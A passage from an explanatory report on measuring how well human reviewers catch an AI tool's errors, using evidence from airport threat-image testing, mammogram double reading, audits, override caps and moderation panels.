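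Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. The screeners they studied differed less from one another than the reviewers in this example do, so the airport needed an average of 214 planted images per person to reach 0.8, and 481 to reach 0.9. In the final half-year, when most scores were high, it needed 324 to reach 0.8, and 82% of screeners hadn't seen that many. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore advises airports to aggregate results before judging anyone.

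An organisation with few cases can pool its reviewers' results instead of measuring each reviewer separately. Twenty reviewers with 40 seeded errors each provide 800 tests, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about 3 or 4 percentage points. For most decisions about the tool or the workload, the team's rate is more useful than individual rates.

### Second reviewers, audits and outcomes

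In a blind second review, another person judges the same case without knowing what the first reviewer decided. This works on real cases and shows where people apply different standards, but it can't detect an error that both people miss. If two reviewers each catch 60% of wrong outputs, together they catch 84% if their misses are independent, but still only 60% if they miss the same cases. Agreement between them is also weak evidence of quality, since two people who approve everything without reading it will always agree.

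Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, has two radiologists read each mammogram independently and calls in a third if they disagree. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared this arrangement in the laboratory with one in which a single reader looked at each image and the time saved was used for planted targets. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, which used blurry discs as tumours, it increased both hits and false alarms but did not clearly improve sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe therefore did not recommend a clinical trial. However, they tested only seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment, so they could easily have missed a moderate improvement. They also cite two studies in which bursts of frequent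 targets did make professional cytologists and baggage screeners more sensitive.

A random audit can estimate the catch rate on real cases if it covers approvals as well as overrides. Suppose reviewer C overrides 105 of 1,000 outputs and approves 895. An expert who doesn't know C's decisions examines 100 of each and finds errors in 57 of the overridden outputs and 4 of the approved ones. Scaling these results to all 1,000 outputs gives about 60 errors caught and 36 missed, a catch rate of about 63%.

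The estimate is less precise than it looks because it depends heavily on those 4 missed errors. A sample of 100 with 4 errors is compatible with a true rate of 1.6% to 9.8%, which would put C's catch rate between 41% and 81%. The expert should therefore examine many more approvals than overrides, or concentrate on cases where errors are likely and weight the results to correct for this. The expert should also check whether anyone changed the AI's inputs, since some pretrial officers did this to get the result they wanted.

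Auditing only overrides makes overriding the only decision a reviewer might have to defend. In the earlier model, this added burden gives reviewers more reason to approve outputs they believe are wrong. Managers may still want to audit only overrides because there are fewer of them and they look like exceptions.

An organisation can compare its reviewers' decisions with later outcomes, which avoids relying on another person's opinion. If a radiologist dismissed an AI's flag for bleeding, the hospital could check whether the patient came back with a bleed. It learns much less when doctors treated a patient because of a flag, since a good recovery could mean that the treatment worked or that the patient never needed it. Courts have the same difficulty with defendants they detain. Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and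 by then it may be using a different AI.

### When a check feels like a trap

The strongest reason to hesitate over testing reviewers is that they may see the tests as spying. In a study described in Boston College's *Curtis Chan*, Michel Anteby and Curtis Chan interviewed 89 employees and managers at one large airport who worked for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers in the United States. The TSA had installed cameras at checkpoints after thousands of passengers complained of missing belongings, although managers thought airline staff were more likely to be responsible. Screeners came to believe that managers were using the cameras to look for any misbehaviour, such as reading a newspaper. They felt that they were constantly watched and that nobody noticed their good work.

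In response, many screeners tried to stay out of sight by taking longer breaks, making extra trips to the bathroom and avoiding their supervisors. Managers treated this as a reason to watch them more closely, which gave the screeners more reason to hide. The study concerned cameras rather than planted images, and it didn't measure how many threats the screeners caught. But someone reviewing an AI's work can easily avoid attention by making whichever decision nobody questions.

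It helps to be open about testing, though an announced test can also cause resentment. In *Airport security contradictions*, Bassetti (2017) studied guards at an Italian airport where government inspectors had stopped posing as passengers and begun to examine guards openly. A guard had to screen four complicated bags in under 30 seconds and could stop the belt only for a bomb. One guard stopped it to zoom in on a tangle of cables, and the examiner told her she shouldn't have. "Here we do security, not... a race!" she complained, objecting to being marked down for what she thought was her job. Bassetti also argues that a change to the airport's threat image system, which planted images on the X-ray monitor, had unplanned effects that could increase guards' resistance. Almost all the guards still preferred working at that monitor, because they rarely had to deal with passengers there.

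Planted cases still seem to serve their purpose when reviewers know they exist. Chen and Howe told people about the planted targets and why they were there, because professional radiologists couldn't be deceived about this in practice. People still became more willing to report a target. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study also knew that the system was monitoring them. An organisation can therefore tell reviewers how many cases it plants, who sees the scores and what happens after a low one, without revealing which cases are tests.

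The evidence on feedback without punishment is weaker. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, people who got feedback on planted targets found 75.1% of the real ones, while people who got none found 68.0%. But the gap wasn't significantly larger in the part of the experiment where the first group received the feedback, so the groups may have differed in ability. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores, but none of these studies compared tests that carry penalties with tests that don't. The model of the reviewer's incentives gives a reason to avoid penalising only missed errors, because a reviewer who can't easily check an output can avoid the penalty by rejecting everything.

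Evidence that reviewers respond better when they help set the rules is mostly indirect. Boston College reports Chan's advice that managers discuss the purpose of monitoring with employees and use it to develop their abilities, but the study didn't test this advice. For their 2022 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed screeners about what made planted images look fake, then had them rate a sample. This at least improves the test, because screeners know best what makes a planted image recognisable. A hospital could similarly let radiologists remove a planted case if they can show that its supposed right answer is doubtful.

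Fixing the system after a justified override, and telling the reviewer about it, might do more for a resentful reviewer than any of this. At Partners HealthCare, angry comments led researchers to dozens of broken alerts. A hospital could write back to the doctor who complained about the beta blocker rule, say that the rule now recognises carvedilol, and thank them for finding the fault. Replying takes little effort and gives doctors a reason to explain their overrides properly. The researchers did not measure whether such a reply changed how doctors treated later alerts.

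### Limits on overrides

Some organisations restrict overrides directly, as Virginia does with its 15% guideline for pretrial officers. A strict 15% limit would reduce the damage reviewer A does. If A rejected 150 of 1,000 outputs at random instead of 900, the result would be 220 errors instead of 820. That is still more than twice as many as the AI would make alone, and A's decisions would be no more informative than before.

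Reviewer C overrides 10.5% of outputs, so the limit would make no difference at first, but it would do the most harm when the AI was least accurate. Suppose a faulty update raises the AI's error rate from 10% to 30%. C would then want to override 215 of every 1,000 outputs, 180 of which would be wrong. The limit would block 65 of those overrides, and about 54 of the 65 would have been correct.

It is better to investigate a high override rate than to cap it. If overrides pass 15%, an auditor can examine a sample to see whether the reviewer or the AI has changed. Meanwhile, reviewers don't have to approve outputs they believe are wrong.

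### Panels for disputed cases

A panel lets several people decide a case that one reviewer finds doubtful. If three people with C's abilities vote independently, the majority will catch 65% of wrong outputs, only slightly more than C's 60%, but the false-override rate will fall from 5% to 0.7%. Panels therefore mainly protect against bad overrides. They can even reduce the catch rate. If each member catches only 40% of wrong outputs, the majority will catch 35%.

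Panels take a lot of labour, so Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built *Venire*, a system that selects cases for panels to review on Reddit, where volunteers moderate the forums. In two earlier studies, moderators' judgements differed from their forums' actual decisions in 26% and 28% of comparisons. Venire learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to vote, and recommends a panel when it predicts disagreement. Moderators can also request a panel. In the version with strict voting, moderators can't see the other votes before casting their own.

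In simulations on a large set of comments that people had rated for toxicity, sending about a third of cases to a panel made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set, for which crowdworkers applied a real forum's rule, 60% of cases had to go to a panel to get similar consistency. But consistent decisions aren't necessarily accurate, since three moderators who all distrust an AI may consistently reject its good decisions.

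A panel that reviews only overrides will never see a wrong output that the reviewer approved. Venire could select such a case without waiting for a complaint, but only if it predicted that the moderators would disagree about it.

### Acting on the results

Test results are only useful if they reach someone who can change the tool or the work. In 2016 the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reported that airports had not submitted some of their threat image results to the TSA's national database, partly because of incompatible software. This limited how much the TSA could use the results to improve training.

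The right response depends on who misses which errors, and when.

| Pattern in the results | First thing to try |
|---|---|
| Nearly everyone misses the same kind of error | Repair the tool, or show the evidence a reviewer needs to notice the error |
| The catch rate falls late in a shift or on busy days | Give reviewers fewer cases or more time |
| One person repeatedly misses errors that colleagues catch | Retrain that person on those errors |
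| One person rejects right and wrong outputs alike | Go through some of the cases together and ask why |
| One person catches many errors and rejects few right outputs | Allow that person more discretion |
| Even the best reviewers catch too few errors | Add another safeguard |

Bail judges differ consistently in how well they use their discretion, so it makes sense to give more discretion to the reviewers who use it best. But the top scorer on one small test is often just lucky, so the organisation should first confirm the result on a new set of cases. If a reviewer rejects everything, the organisation should talk to them before ordering any training, since they may know about a fault that the test designers have counted as a right answer.

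To decide whether it can rely on the review, an organisation has to say in advance how many errors it could accept. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 benefit decisions a month, 200 of them wrong, and the agency decides that no more than 40 wrong decisions should take effect. Its reviewers would have to catch 80% of the errors. If they catch 60% of 400 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 65%, and roughly 80 wrong decisions will get through each month, or more if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

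The agency could try to halve the AI's error rate, which would reduce the number of missed errors to 40 if reviewers still caught 60%. They might catch a smaller share, however, because errors would be rarer. The agency could also add a second safeguard that catches half of the errors the reviewers miss. An automatic comparison with payroll records would probably work better than a second reviewer with the same file, who may well miss the same errors. If neither is enough, the agency should stop using the AI for these decisions.

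Until an organisation has something that works, it should stop telling applicants and regulators that human review protects them from the AI's mistakes. It can still keep the reviewers to hear appeals and explain decisions to the people affected.
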